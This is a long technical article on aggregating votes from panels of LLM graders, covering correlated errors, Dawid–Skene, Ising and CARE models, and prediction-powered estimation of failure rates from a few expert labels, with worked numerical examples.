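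Results from a similar task aren't a reliable guide either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best grader on SNLI, 6.5 points ahead of the panel. On MNLI, which asks the same kind of question about different texts, it scored 68.3%, 3.7 points behind the panel.

Kohli reconciles these results with the earlier success of panels by incorrectly stating that Verga and colleagues compared their panel with the average grader. They mainly compared it with GPT-4, and they also reported results for each member. The panel's kappa was slightly higher than its best member's on two of three question-answering datasets and slightly lower on the third. In ranking chatbots, the panel's scores had a correlation of 0.917 with the human ranking, compared with 0.883 for its best members.

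Later results are also mixed. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product data for online shops. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.36, which made them equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel was right on 95% of items and beat every individual grader. Mixing model families did help here, as three families with one prompt each scored 91.8%, against 89.9% for one family with three prompts.

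The panel's majority had already agreed with 89% of the reference labels, and no expert had settled those labels individually. A grader that correctly disagreed with the majority on those items would be marked wrong. An expert who checked 400 of these labels overturned 3%, so this bias could explain much of the panel's roughly two-point lead over the best model family.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested newer graders on nine sets of human-labeled items. The median of the graders' marks was never significantly more accurate than the best single grader. As in Kohli's study, the best grader was identified in hindsight.

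With 60 labels, an equal vote is therefore usually safer than relying on a single grader, unless one has a large lead.

### Newer graders share more errors

Kohli's models date from 2024 and 2025. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 mostly newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on the same three language-inference datasets. Together they had 1.97 effective votes on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI, fewer than Kohli's nine graders had.

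*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.56 between the errors of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. At that correlation, the three graders are equivalent to 1.41 independent votes. The errors of five small open models had a correlation of 0.20. Two earlier papers, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

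Some of this correlation may come from the reference labels. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that noise in these labels appears as an error that all the graders share. When an expert marks an answer wrongly, every grader that marks it correctly seems to make the same mistake. Suppose each grader is right on 90% of answers, the expert labels are wrong on 10%, and all these errors are independent. The measured error correlation is then 0.39, and nine such graders appear to have 2.18 effective votes, the same as Kohli's panel on MNLI.

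The effect is stronger for accurate graders because label errors make up more of their apparent mistakes. The three newer models in Hossain and colleagues' test were each right on about 92% of pairs. If 4% of the reference labels were wrong and the models' real errors were independent, their measured correlation would still be 0.43. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of label errors by reversing up to 10% of the labels, and the mean correlation rose only from 0.21 to 0.23. But they used small open models that were wrong more than a third of the time, so the result is weak evidence about the most accurate graders.

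Shared leniency also raises the correlation between graders' errors, even if those errors are independent once we know whether the answer is good or bad. At a failure rate of 20%, the five lenient graders from earlier, each with a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 95%, have an error correlation of 0.36 because they all make most of their mistakes on bad answers. Here the team should give fail votes more weight than pass votes, instead of treating the graders as copies. Calculating the correlation separately for good and bad answers distinguishes shared leniency from a tendency to misjudge the same answers. When Kohli did this for each correct label on MNLI, the panel still had only 1.85 to 2.40 effective votes, so a shared preference for certain labels doesn't explain the result.

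### Effective votes don't determine accuracy

A panel with a higher number of effective votes can still be less accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small open ones, the panel had 3.83 effective votes and its majority was right on 91.5% of RewardBench pairs. A panel of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had 1.41 effective votes but was right on 93.3%.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out that pairwise correlations don't determine how often all the models are wrong at once. This holds even when every grader is equally accurate. Suppose three graders are each wrong on 20 of 100 answers, and each pair shares eight errors. The error correlation is 0.25 and the panel has 2.0 effective votes. If every pair shares the same eight errors, the majority is wrong on those eight answers and right on 92%. If each pair shares a different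 eight, the majority is wrong on 24 and right on 76%, which is worse than the 80% each grader gets alone.

### Weights from the inverse error-correlation matrix

In principle, a team can use the shared errors to choose better weights. If the panel's score for an answer is the weighted share of graders that fail it, the expected squared error of that score is

sum over all pairs of graders *i* and *j* of *w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ*M*ᵢⱼ,

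where *w*ᵢ is grader *i*'s weight and *M*ᵢⱼ is the share of answers that *i* and *j* both get wrong. The sum includes each grader paired with itself, and *M*ᵢᵢ is its error rate. As *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) explains, weights based only on each grader's own error ignore every other entry in this matrix. Inverting the matrix gives the weights that minimise the squared error. Kohli's version inverts the matrix of error correlations instead, which ignores differences in accuracy.

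This method gives less weight to graders that make similar errors. If two graders' errors have a correlation of 0.8 and a third grader's errors are independent of both, inverting the correlation matrix gives the first two graders 26% of the weight each and the third 47%.

But it can also produce strange weights. Suppose graders X and Y are each wrong on six of 60 answers and share two of those errors. Z is wrong on 12 answers, including all ten that X or Y gets wrong. Inverting *M* gives X and Y weights of 75% each and Z a weight of −50%. This works well on these 60 answers because subtracting half of Z's vote cancels part of every mistake X or Y makes. But if Z still made 12 errors and shared only five with each of X and Y, its weight would be −17%. The weight would be zero with four shared errors and 10% with three.

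Five graders have ten pairwise correlations to estimate, and nine have 36. In the running example, A is wrong on four answers and B on six, so a correlation near 0.39 would mean that they share about two errors. One shared error more or fewer would change the estimated correlation by 0.22. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) notes that such noise can leave estimated weights further from the best weights than equal weights are. Kohli's inverse-correlation weights were unreliable even when fitted on 800 labeled items at a time. They beat the majority vote by 1.4 points on RewardBench but did 2.5 points worse on AlphaNLI.

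### Shrinking the matrix and grouping similar graders

Shrinkage can also make these weights more stable. In the example with X, Y and Z, the team could move each error rate halfway to the average, and each pair's shared errors halfway to the average for all pairs. Z's weight would then change from −50% to −4%, and X and Y would get 52% each.

Full shrinkage gives every grader the same estimated error rate and every pair the same estimated number of shared errors. Equal weights are then optimal (*Forecast combinations*, 2022), so a high average correlation is not a reason to change the weights. Correlations matter for weighting only if some graders' errors overlap more than others', and 60 labels are rarely enough to measure those differences.

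Hossain and colleagues also used correlations to rank the panel's decisions by how much independent support they had, keeping only the highest-ranked ones. On eight fact-checking datasets, this was no more precise than ranking by the size of the majority. *CARE* (2026) models influences that several graders may share, such as an answer's length or style, but this requires estimating more quantities.

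Grouping similar graders is simpler. The team treats each group as one grader and divides its weight among the members. Versions of the same model with different prompts are an obvious group, but grouping models from the same company is less obvious because model family mattered so little in Kohli's results. Some close matches are also hard to predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

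The team can find near-copies without any expert labels by comparing the graders' marks on all 5,000 answers. If two graders are each wrong on 10% of answers but disagree on only 1%, they must both be wrong on 9.5%, so their errors have a correlation of 0.94. The reworded copy of E would never disagree with the original. Giving each version half of E's weight would bring their total weight back to 1.73, and A would outvote them again.

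## Inferring reliability from the graders' own votes: the Dawid–Skene model

With only 12 expert fails, the team has just a rough idea of each grader's sensitivity. The graders' votes on the other 4,940 answers can also help estimate their reliability. If four graders usually agree and the fifth often differs from them, the fifth is probably the weakest.

Dawid and Skene (1979) built a model on this idea in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They wanted to estimate how often clinicians make errors in patient records when nobody knows the true answer. In one of their datasets, five anaesthetists rated the same patients' fitness for surgery.

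The model assumes that each answer has a hidden true label, which is bad with probability π, the failure rate. Each grader has a fixed table of error rates. For pass/fail marks, the table reduces to a sensitivity and a specificity. The model also assumes conditional independence, so the probability of any set of votes on an answer is

π × (product of each vote's probability if the answer is bad) + (1 − π) × (product of each vote's probability if it is good).

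Multiplying together the probabilities of each answer's votes gives the likelihood. Fitting the model means finding the failure rate and the graders' error rates that make the actual votes most probable.

### One round of EM on six answers

The expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm estimates the true labels and the graders' error rates together. It starts with a guess at the labels, then alternates between two steps. The first estimates each grader's error rates from the current labels, and the second uses those rates and Bayes' rule to work out each answer's probable label.

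Suppose three graders, R, S and T, mark six answers. We can start by guessing that the chance an answer is bad equals the share of graders that fail it.

| Answer | R | S | T | Starting chance of bad | Chance after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fail | fail | fail | 100% | 98% |
| 2 | fail | fail | pass | 67% | 89% |
| 3 | fail | pass | pass | 33% | 25% |
| 4 | pass | pass | fail | 33% | 11% |
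| 5 | pass | pass | pass | 0% | 2% |
| 6 | pass | pass | pass | 0% | 2% |

The starting chances add up to 2.33 expected bad answers out of six, a failure rate of 39%. R fails answers 1 to 3, which account for 2 of those 2.33, so its estimated sensitivity is 86%. It passes answers 4 to 6, which account for 2.67 of the 3.67 expected good answers, so its estimated specificity is 73%. The same calculation gives S a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 91%, and gives T a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 82%.

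These rates then update the labels. For answer 2, which R and S fail and T passes, the two parts of the formula are

- if bad: 0.389 × 0.857 × 0.714 × 0.429 = 0.102
- if good: 0.611 × 0.273 × 0.091 × 0.818 = 0.012

The chance that answer 2 is bad is therefore 0.102 / (0.102 + 0.012), or 89%. Answers 3 and 4 each have one fail vote and started with the same estimated chance of being bad. Answer 4's estimate is now lower because R passed it, and R seems to miss few bad answers.

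The algorithm repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. No round lowers the likelihood, and Dawid and Skene called the method "slow but sure". It can still settle on a local maximum of the likelihood rather than the highest one, so running it from several starting guesses is sensible.

### Why the model needs three graders

*Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) compares the number of unknowns with the number of independent observed frequencies to explain when votes alone can reveal graders' error rates. With pass/fail marks, *n* graders have 2*n* error rates, and the true failure rate brings the number of unknowns to 2*n* + 1. The votes can form 2ⁿ patterns, whose frequencies must add up to 100%, so they provide 2ⁿ − 1 independent numbers.

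Two graders' votes supply only three independent numbers, too few to estimate five unknowns: the true failure rate and each grader's sensitivity and specificity. Suppose each grader fails 20% of answers, including 10% that they both fail. The true failure rate could be 10%, with both graders having a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 88%. It could also be 30%, with a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 96%. Both explanations fit the votes equally well, however many answers the graders mark.

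Three graders supply seven numbers for seven unknowns, which is just enough. Five supply 31 numbers for 11 unknowns, and the team can use the extra 20 to test whether the model fits.

Walter and Irwig fitted the model to 1,692 chest X-rays of asbestos workers. Three radiologists had each recorded whether they saw pleural thickening, a scarring of the lining around the lungs. The model estimated that they missed 24%, 36% and 25% of cases. Scoring them against their own majority vote would have put these rates at 15%, 25% and 16%, because a case that two radiologists miss counts as healthy.

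The second radiologist looks the least accurate, but Walter and Irwig point out that the results are also consistent with the other two making the same mistakes. With three readers, estimating the model's parameters uses all the independent counts in the data, leaving none to test that explanation.

### Label switching

Even with enough graders, you can't tell from the votes alone which hidden group is the bad one. Suppose the failure rate is 20% and a grader has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 98%. Swapping the names of the groups gives a failure rate of 80%, a sensitivity of 2% and a specificity of 25%. The likelihood stays the same if the team makes this swap for every grader, a problem statisticians call label switching.

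Starting EM from the majority vote usually leads it to the version in which most graders are better than chance. A few expert labels identify the correct version more reliably. If a grader is right on 90% of both good and bad answers, each expert label that matches its vote multiplies the odds of the correct version over the swapped one by nine, so three matches multiply them by 729.

### Two copies and one good grader

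The model's most serious weakness is that it treats agreement as evidence of accuracy. Suppose half the answers are bad. Two graders always give identical marks and are right on 70% of answers, while a third is right on 90% and its errors are independent of theirs.

The copies agree with each other on every answer. Each agrees with the good grader on 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of answers. If two graders with accuracies *p* and *q* really were conditionally independent, their agreement would satisfy

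2 × agreement − 1 = (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1).

The copies have the same accuracy and agree 100% of the time, so (2*p* − 1)² = 1 and *p* = 100%. The good grader's accuracy *q* then satisfies 2*q* − 1 = 2 × 0.66 − 1, so *q* = 66%.

The Dawid–Skene model therefore rates the copies as perfect and the best grader as the worst. It marks every answer as the copies do and assigns each mark a probability of 100%, but 30% of the marks are wrong. An equal vote would give the same marks, since the copies outvote the third grader, but it wouldn't attach a false probability to them. Adding more answers doesn't help, because the wrong solution reproduces the frequency of every vote pattern exactly.

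The ranking can be wrong even when the copies aren't exact. If the errors of the two 70% graders have a correlation of 0.39, the average Kohli measured on MNLI, the model estimates their accuracy at 85% and the good grader's at 73%. In this example, the ranking is wrong at any correlation above 0.19.

In a panel of similar models, the largest group with shared habits tends to determine which labels Dawid–Skene treats as correct, and any grader that disagrees with that group gets a lower reliability estimate. Choosing graders from different companies may not prevent this, because the two models in each of Kohli's three most correlated pairs came from different companies.

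On real data, the results vary widely. In Kohli's tests, the model was never more than 1.3 points from a majority vote. The experiments in *CARE* used panels of 11 to 20 small models, and the differences were larger:

| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 54.6% |
| CivilComments | 69.1% | 73.5% |
| PKU-BETTER | 70.1% | 55.1% |
| PKU-SAFER | 69.8% | 54.8% |
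| SHP | 62.6% | 61.2% |
| Summarize | 60.0% | 70.5% |

Without expert labels, a team couldn't tell whether its own data resembled Summarize, where the model gained more than 10 points, or PKU-BETTER, where it lost 15.

The Dawid–Skene model's confidence is also a weak guide to which marks are correct. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) used it to rank a panel's decisions by uncertainty. On Chatbot Arena, the majority vote of 17 graders was wrong on 34% of test items. In the half where the model's confidence was highest, the error rate was still 22%. On HaluEval, a test of spotting made-up facts, the error rate fell from 19% to 12%.

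### Adding the expert labels

Expert labels are easy to add to the model. For an unlabelled answer, the likelihood is the sum of the "bad" and "good" terms, because either could be true. For a labelled answer, it includes only the term that matches the expert's label. In EM, this means fixing the answer's probability of being bad at 100% or 0%.

If the model's assumptions hold, the expert labels show which group is bad, and the graders' votes on about 1,000 bad answers give far more precise estimates of the error rates than the 12 answers that experts failed could.

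If the model's assumptions are wrong, 60 expert labels can't correct the error introduced by 4,940 unlabelled answers. In the earlier example with two copies and a good grader, suppose experts have labelled 60 of 5,000 answers. The good grader is right on 54 of the 60 and the copies on only 42, which clearly contradicts the idea that the copies are perfect. But the model assumes that graders make errors independently, in which case two graders with 70% accuracy should disagree on 42% of answers. The copies never disagree, so under the model each unlabelled answer is further evidence that they are more than 70% accurate.

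The log-likelihood of the 60 labels is about 140 units higher under the true accuracies than under the false ones, but that of the unlabelled answers is about 2,800 units higher under the false ones. The combined fit therefore estimates the copies' accuracy at 99.6% and the good grader's at 66%, almost the same as it would without any expert labels.

One remedy is to multiply the unlabelled part of the log-likelihood by a fraction, so that it counts as much as a smaller number of answers. These are the fitted accuracies at different settings, assuming a 50% failure rate and equal error rates on good and bad answers:

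| Weight of the 4,940 unlabelled answers | Copies | Good grader |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 99.6% | 66% |
| Same as 60 answers | 82% | 80% |
| Same as 10 answers | 71% | 89% |
| None | 70% | 90% |

Even when the unlabelled answers count no more than the labelled ones, the model ranks the graders wrongly. At a weight low enough to be safe, the unlabelled answers add almost nothing. The best weight depends on how badly the graders violate conditional independence, which the team can't estimate well from few labels. The team should therefore choose a low weight in advance instead of searching for the one that gives the best score.

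The team could also use priors centred on the measured error rates, but the unlabelled answers would overwhelm them just as easily as they overwhelm the labels. For grader A, which caught 9 of 12 bad answers, a Beta prior equivalent to nine catches and three misses has the same effect on its sensitivity as fixing those 12 labels in the likelihood. (Doing both would count the labels twice.) To match the 10-answer row in the table, the priors would have to be as strong as about 30,000 labels. At that strength, it is simpler to shrink the measured error rates as described earlier and then hold them fixed.

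### Checking the fitted error rates

The 60 labels may be most informative as a test of the model. The team fits the model to the votes alone and compares the fitted error rates with the experts' marks. In the example with exact copies, the fit rates the copies as 100% accurate, but the experts' marks show that they graded 18 of the 60 answers wrongly.

The test can also detect partial overlap. At an error correlation of 0.39, the fitted values are 85% for the copies and 73% for the good grader. Both fall outside the intervals from 60 labels, which are about 57% to 80% for the copies and 80% to 95% for the good grader. The test is much weaker for sensitivity when the labels include only 12 fails. A fitted sensitivity of 90% for grader A would pass, even though its sensitivity measured against the expert labels was 75%.

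With five graders, the team can also check the model without labels by comparing the actual frequency of each vote pattern with the frequency the model predicts. If all five fail the same answer far more often than predicted, they probably make some of the same errors. But a good fit doesn't show that the model's hidden groups correspond to good and bad answers. If length affects most of the graders' votes, for example, the groups could be long and short answers.

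### Bayesian Dawid–Skene for win rates

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators*, tested expert labels in both roles while estimating how often people prefer one text generator's output to another's. When people had labelled some of the same comparisons, the researchers treated those labels as known truths. When the human labels came from a different pair of generators, the researchers used them only to set priors on the graders' accuracy. They kept these priors weak, each worth about two labels, because the graders' accuracy might differ between pairs.

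GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, each with three prompts, served as six graders on three datasets of stories and summaries. The table shows the average error in the estimated win rate, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Graders' raw win rate | Dawid–Skene, no human labels | Dawid–Skene, priors from other generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANNA | 7.9 | 12.9 | 8.4 |
| OpenMEVA-MANS | 6.5 | 6.5 | 3.4 |
| SummEval | 16.7 | 12.5 | 11.5 |

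Without human labels, Dawid–Skene improved results on one dataset, made no difference on another and made them worse on HANNA. The priors improved all three results, but the result on HANNA was still slightly worse than with the raw win rate. Three prompts for the same model are likely to share many errors, so this panel was a hard test of the conditional independence assumption.

Gao and colleagues also tested the model on three other datasets, with a simulated 80% win rate and no human labels. The model reduced the error slightly on LLMBar (from 14.2 to 14.0 points) and more on LLMEval² (from 17.8 to 15.7), but increased it on MT-Bench (from 16.2 to 19.0).

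Accuracy improved as people labelled a larger share of the same comparisons. Gao and colleagues concluded that labelling about 30% was generally enough to beat the raw win rate. For the team's 5,000 answers, that would be 1,500 labels. The team has labels for only 60, or 1.2%.

### Ising models: adding links between graders

A more ambitious approach is to drop the assumption of conditional independence. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, borrowed a model from physics, where it describes how neighbouring atoms in a magnet tend to line up. For a given true label,

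log probability of the votes = constant + sum of *h*ⱼ over the graders that vote fail + sum of *W*ⱼₖ over the pairs that both vote fail.

Each *h*ⱼ describes how readily grader *j* fails answers of that kind, and each *W*ⱼₖ describes how strongly graders *j* and *k* tend to fail them together. If every *W*ⱼₖ is zero, the model is the Dawid–Skene model.

If the graders' votes depend on one another in the same way for good and bad answers, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but with weights that account for this dependence. If the dependence differs, the rule also needs weights for pairs of votes. In an extreme case, every grader fails half of the good answers and half of the bad ones, but the graders agree with one another more often on bad answers. Each vote alone is then uninformative, and a rule that assumes conditional independence does no better than ignoring the votes, but a rule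 based on the size of the majority, whichever side wins, becomes almost perfect as the panel grows.

Balasubramanian and colleagues also give an example with three graders, two of which are closely linked. For one pattern of votes, a rule that uses each grader's exact error rates but assumes independence puts the chance of the "1" label at 96.8%, when the correct figure is 3.8%. But that pattern occurs on only about 0.25% of items. The published probabilities imply that the independence rule is right on 83.8% of all items and the best possible rule on 86.2%. The example is also artificial, since the two linked graders vote for the wrong label most of the time.

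The results on real data are more encouraging. The researchers used six graders, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Llama 4, and fitted every model on 1,000 to 3,000 items without using true labels.

| Task | Equal vote | Weighted vote assuming independence | Ising, same links for both labels | Ising, different links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a passage | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
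| Toxicity of a comment | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Accuracy of a summary | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

These are large gains for a method that needs no labels, but the method has many unknowns to estimate. For five graders, the version with different links has 31 unknowns (ten *h* values, 20 links and a failure rate). That is the most the votes can determine, so no data is left to test the fit. The version with shared links has 21 unknowns. With three or four graders, the version with different links has more unknowns than the votes can determine.

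A flexible model can also attribute agreement to either the true label or links between graders, and votes alone may not distinguish these explanations well. Balasubramanian and colleagues recommend starting with the independence model and adding links only if the votes remain correlated after accounting for the estimated labels. They also suggest checking whether different starting guesses give the same result and whether the predicted probabilities match a small set of labels.

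### CARE: separating quality from shared bias

*CARE* handles shared errors differently, by assuming that the graders' scores reflect both a hidden quality and one or more hidden confounders that influence several graders at once. It has two versions.

CARE-SVD is for numerical scores. It takes the inverse of the scores' covariance matrix, which shows how each pair of graders is related once the other graders are accounted for, and splits it into two parts. One part captures a few direct links between particular graders, and the other captures a small number of influences that many graders share. CARE-Tensor is for categories and preferences. It sorts the graders into three groups that should be independent once the hidden variables are known, then estimates those variables from how the groups vary together. It needs three groups for much the same reason that Dawid–Skene needs three graders.

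Both versions have a harder form of label switching, because they must determine which hidden influence is quality. By default, CARE picks the strongest influence the graders share. If that is a bias toward long answers, CARE will treat length as quality. The researchers suggest using a small set of human-rated items to choose the influence instead. This could be a good use of 60 labels, since picking one of two or three candidates takes much less information than estimating a full set of weights.

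CARE-SVD had the lowest error on each of six datasets with numerical scores. On UltraFeedback, it reduced error by 9% compared with a simple average. The headline reduction of 26.8% is relative to a majority vote, which is a poor way to combine numerical scores.

On five of the six datasets in the earlier table, at least one version of CARE beat every competing method. CARE-SVD beat the majority vote on only three of the six, and on SHP it scored 54.3% against the majority's 62.6%. CARE-Tensor beat the majority on all six, by 3 to 21 points, so on this evidence it is the better choice for pass/fail marks. But these panels had at least 11 graders, and splitting five graders into three groups would leave at least one group with a single member.

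### AGORA: when quality is a matter of degree

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that all bad answers are equally easy to catch. In practice, some are obviously bad and others are borderline, so the graders' errors are correlated even if the graders have nothing else in common. Suppose half of the bad answers are obvious and half are borderline, and each grader catches 95% of the obvious ones and 55% of the borderline ones, for an overall sensitivity of 75%. Two such graders would both miss 6.3% of bad answers if their errors were conditionally independent, but they both miss 10.3% because their misses are concentrated on the borderline answers.

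Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, replaces the two hidden groups with a continuous quality, using methods that psychologists developed for scoring tests. Each grader has a reliability, which describes how sharply its scores rise with quality, and thresholds that describe how strict it is. On a five-point scale, this takes five numbers per grader, compared with 20 for Dawid–Skene, which treats the scores as unrelated categories.

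Ahn tested the method on 100 random panels of five graders, drawn from ten models that included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. No method used human labels. The table shows each method's rank correlation with human ratings, using 50 items or the whole dataset.

| Method | SummEval, 50 / all | Topical-Chat, 50 / all | WMT22, 50 / all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.518 / 0.543 | 0.715 / 0.703 | 0.441 / 0.434 |
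| Average without highest and lowest | 0.536 / 0.558 | 0.718 / 0.705 | 0.439 / 0.438 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.514 / 0.561 | 0.702 / 0.717 | 0.420 / 0.438 |
| AGORA | 0.545 / 0.568 | 0.728 / 0.729 | 0.450 / 0.439 |

Dawid–Skene did worse than a plain average on all three datasets with 50 items, but better on all three with every item (360 to 19,725, depending on the dataset). AGORA had the highest correlation throughout, but its lead was small. Dropping each item's highest and lowest scores before averaging, which requires no model, gave more than half of AGORA's improvement on SummEval.

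Ahn also proves that if quality is continuous, the Dawid–Skene model can retain a fixed error however many items are graded. Ahn measures accuracy by the squared correlation between a method's scores and the true quality, where 1 is perfect. In simulations with a five-point scale and five graders, Dawid–Skene's accuracy levelled off only 0.002 to 0.004 below the best possible. With 40 graders, the gap was 0.050 to 0.055. This error is therefore negligible for a panel of five, and the extra numbers that Dawid–Skene has to estimate are a bigger problem.

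AGORA helps the team less if its graders only mark pass or fail. Ahn shows that with two quality levels and two possible marks, the two models are equivalent and need the same amount of data. To benefit, the team would have to have its graders score on a longer scale. AGORA also assumes that graders err independently once an answer's quality is known, so two copies of a weak grader would still be rated highly reliable because they agree with each other.

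## Estimating a failure rate from many grades and few expert labels

A team that only needs the failure rate might average the panel's weighted votes. Each answer gets the weighted share of graders that fail it, and the mean of those shares over all 5,000 answers becomes the estimate. With agreement weights for graders A to E and the error rates measured on the 60 labels, this gives

average vote = 7.3% + 0.62 × true failure rate.

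The 7.3% is the graders' weighted average rate of failing good answers, and 0.62 is their weighted average Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1). As with a single grader, the average vote is accurate only near one failure rate. It is 19.7% when the true rate is 20%, but 10.4% when the true rate is 5%.

At a 5% failure rate, 91% of the votes by weight are correct, but the estimated failure rate is about twice the true rate. For every 100 answers, the votes miss the equivalent of 1.6 of the five bad ones and wrongly fail the equivalent of seven good ones. Changing the weights changes the 7.3% and the 0.62, but positive weights that add up to one can make them 0 and 1, respectively, only if all the graders used are perfect.

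Grading more answers with a biased automated grader narrows the confidence interval without correcting the estimate. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) compared machine translation systems using an automated grader alone. The resulting 95% intervals were very narrow and contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time.

### Two ways to correct the total

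If the team knows a grader's sensitivity and specificity, it can solve the equation for the share of fails backwards:

failure rate = (share marked fail + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for automated graders. Grader F failed nine of the 12 bad answers (0.75) and passed 43 of the 48 good ones (0.896). If it fails 26% of the 4,940 answers without expert labels, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is (0.26 + 0.896 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.896 − 1), or 24.1%.

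Prediction-powered inference (PPI) measures the grader's net error directly:

failure rate = grader's fail rate on the unlabelled answers + average of (expert mark − grader's mark) on the labelled ones.

A fail counts as 1 and a pass as 0. On the 60 labelled answers, the experts failed 12 and F failed 14. The correction is therefore (12 − 14)/60, or −3.3 percentage points, and the estimate is 22.7%.

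The two methods are more alike than they look. Both start from the experts' own fail rate on the labelled answers and adjust it:

estimate = experts' fail rate + λ × (grader's fail rate on unlabelled answers − grader's fail rate on labelled answers).

F failed 23.3% of the 60 labelled answers and 26% of the rest, which suggests that the labelled answers happened to be slightly better than average. The factor λ determines how much to raise the experts' 20% failure rate in response. It is 1 in PPI and 1/J in Rogan–Gladen, which is 1.55 for F. If λ is 0, the team ignores the grader.

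If the team draws the labelled answers at random, the grader's two fail rates have the same expected value. The PPI estimate is therefore unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, and the choice of λ affects only the estimate's noise.

### PPI++ and the tuning factor

PPI++ chooses the λ that minimises the noise. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out the calculation. When there are far more unlabelled answers than labelled ones,

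variance of the estimate = (variance of expert marks + λ² × variance of grades − 2λ × covariance of the two) / number of labels.

For F, the variance of the expert marks is 0.16, the variance of the grades is 0.179 and the covariance is 0.103. The λ² term grows faster than the λ term, so the variance first falls and then rises as λ increases. Setting the derivative to zero gives the lowest point:

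best λ = covariance / variance of grades = 0.103 / 0.179 = 0.58.

This is the slope of an ordinary regression of expert marks on grades. (With fewer unlabelled answers, the team also divides by 1 + labelled/unlabelled, which is 1.01 here.) Putting the best λ back into the formula gives

variance = variance of expert marks × (1 − ρ²) / number of labels,

where ρ is the correlation between the grades and the expert marks. For F, ρ is 0.61 and ρ² is 0.37. The standard error falls from 5.2 percentage points to 4.1, so the 60 labels do the work of 60 / (1 − 0.37), or about 96.

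| Method | λ | Estimate with grader F | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 0 | 20.0% | 5.2 points |
| PPI++ | 0.58 | 21.5% | 4.1 points |
| PPI | 1 | 22.7% | 4.7 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.55 | 24.1% | 6.7 points |

The PPI++ interval runs from about 13.5% to 29.6%, or roughly 680 to 1,480 bad answers out of 5,000. The labels alone gave a range of 600 to 1,600, so adding the 5,000 grades narrowed the range by about a fifth, a modest improvement for that many grades.

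Substituting λ = 1/J into the variance formula shows that Rogan–Gladen beats ignoring F and using the expert labels alone only if ρ² is above one half. Lee and colleagues derive an equivalent condition for graders whose sensitivity and specificity are equal. By their formula, a grader with 90% sensitivity and specificity helps only when the true failure rate is between 17% and 83%.

Here are the standard errors for the five original graders, in percentage points, treating their measured error rates as the true ones:

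| Grader | ρ² | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ | 60 labels do the work of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.61 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 155 |
| B | 0.54 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 130 |
| C | 0.45 | 5.7 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 109 |
| D | 0.14 | 12.8 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 70 |
| E | 0.27 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 82 |

The savings in the last column are uncertain. With 60 labels, a measured correlation of 0.61 is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.42 to 0.75, so using F could make the 60 labels as informative as 73 to 136 labels would be without it.

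A team can use the same rule to plan how many expert labels to collect. To estimate a 20% failure rate to within five percentage points, the team needs about 246 labels without a grader, 154 with grader F and 95 with grader A.

An automated grader saves fewer expert labels when failures are rare. If F keeps its sensitivity and specificity but the failure rate drops to 5%, its ρ² falls from 0.37 to 0.17, and 60 labels with F give an estimate only as precise as 72 labels without it. Chen and colleagues saw this in skin images, of which 1.8% showed melanoma. Their best classifier ranked a random melanoma above a random harmless image 83% of the time, but it reduced the labels needed only from 1,334 to 1,296. In a dataset of pancreas cells split almost evenly between two types, a classifier with a ρ² of 0.98 reduced the number from 785 to 306. The reduction would have been larger with more than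 500 unlabelled cells, because the average of the predictions on those cells was itself noisy.

### Weights for several graders

PPI++ extends naturally to a panel. Each grader gets its own λ, and the team adds up the adjustments. The λs that minimise the variance satisfy one equation per grader *j*:

sum over graders *k* of λₖ × covariance(*j*, *k*) = covariance(*j*, expert).

The weights are the coefficients from regressing the expert labels on all the grades at once. In matrix form, they are the inverse of the grades' covariance matrix multiplied by the vector of the grades' covariances with the expert labels. The variance formula is the same as before, except that the regression's R² replaces ρ². R² is the share of the variance in the expert labels that the grades together explain.

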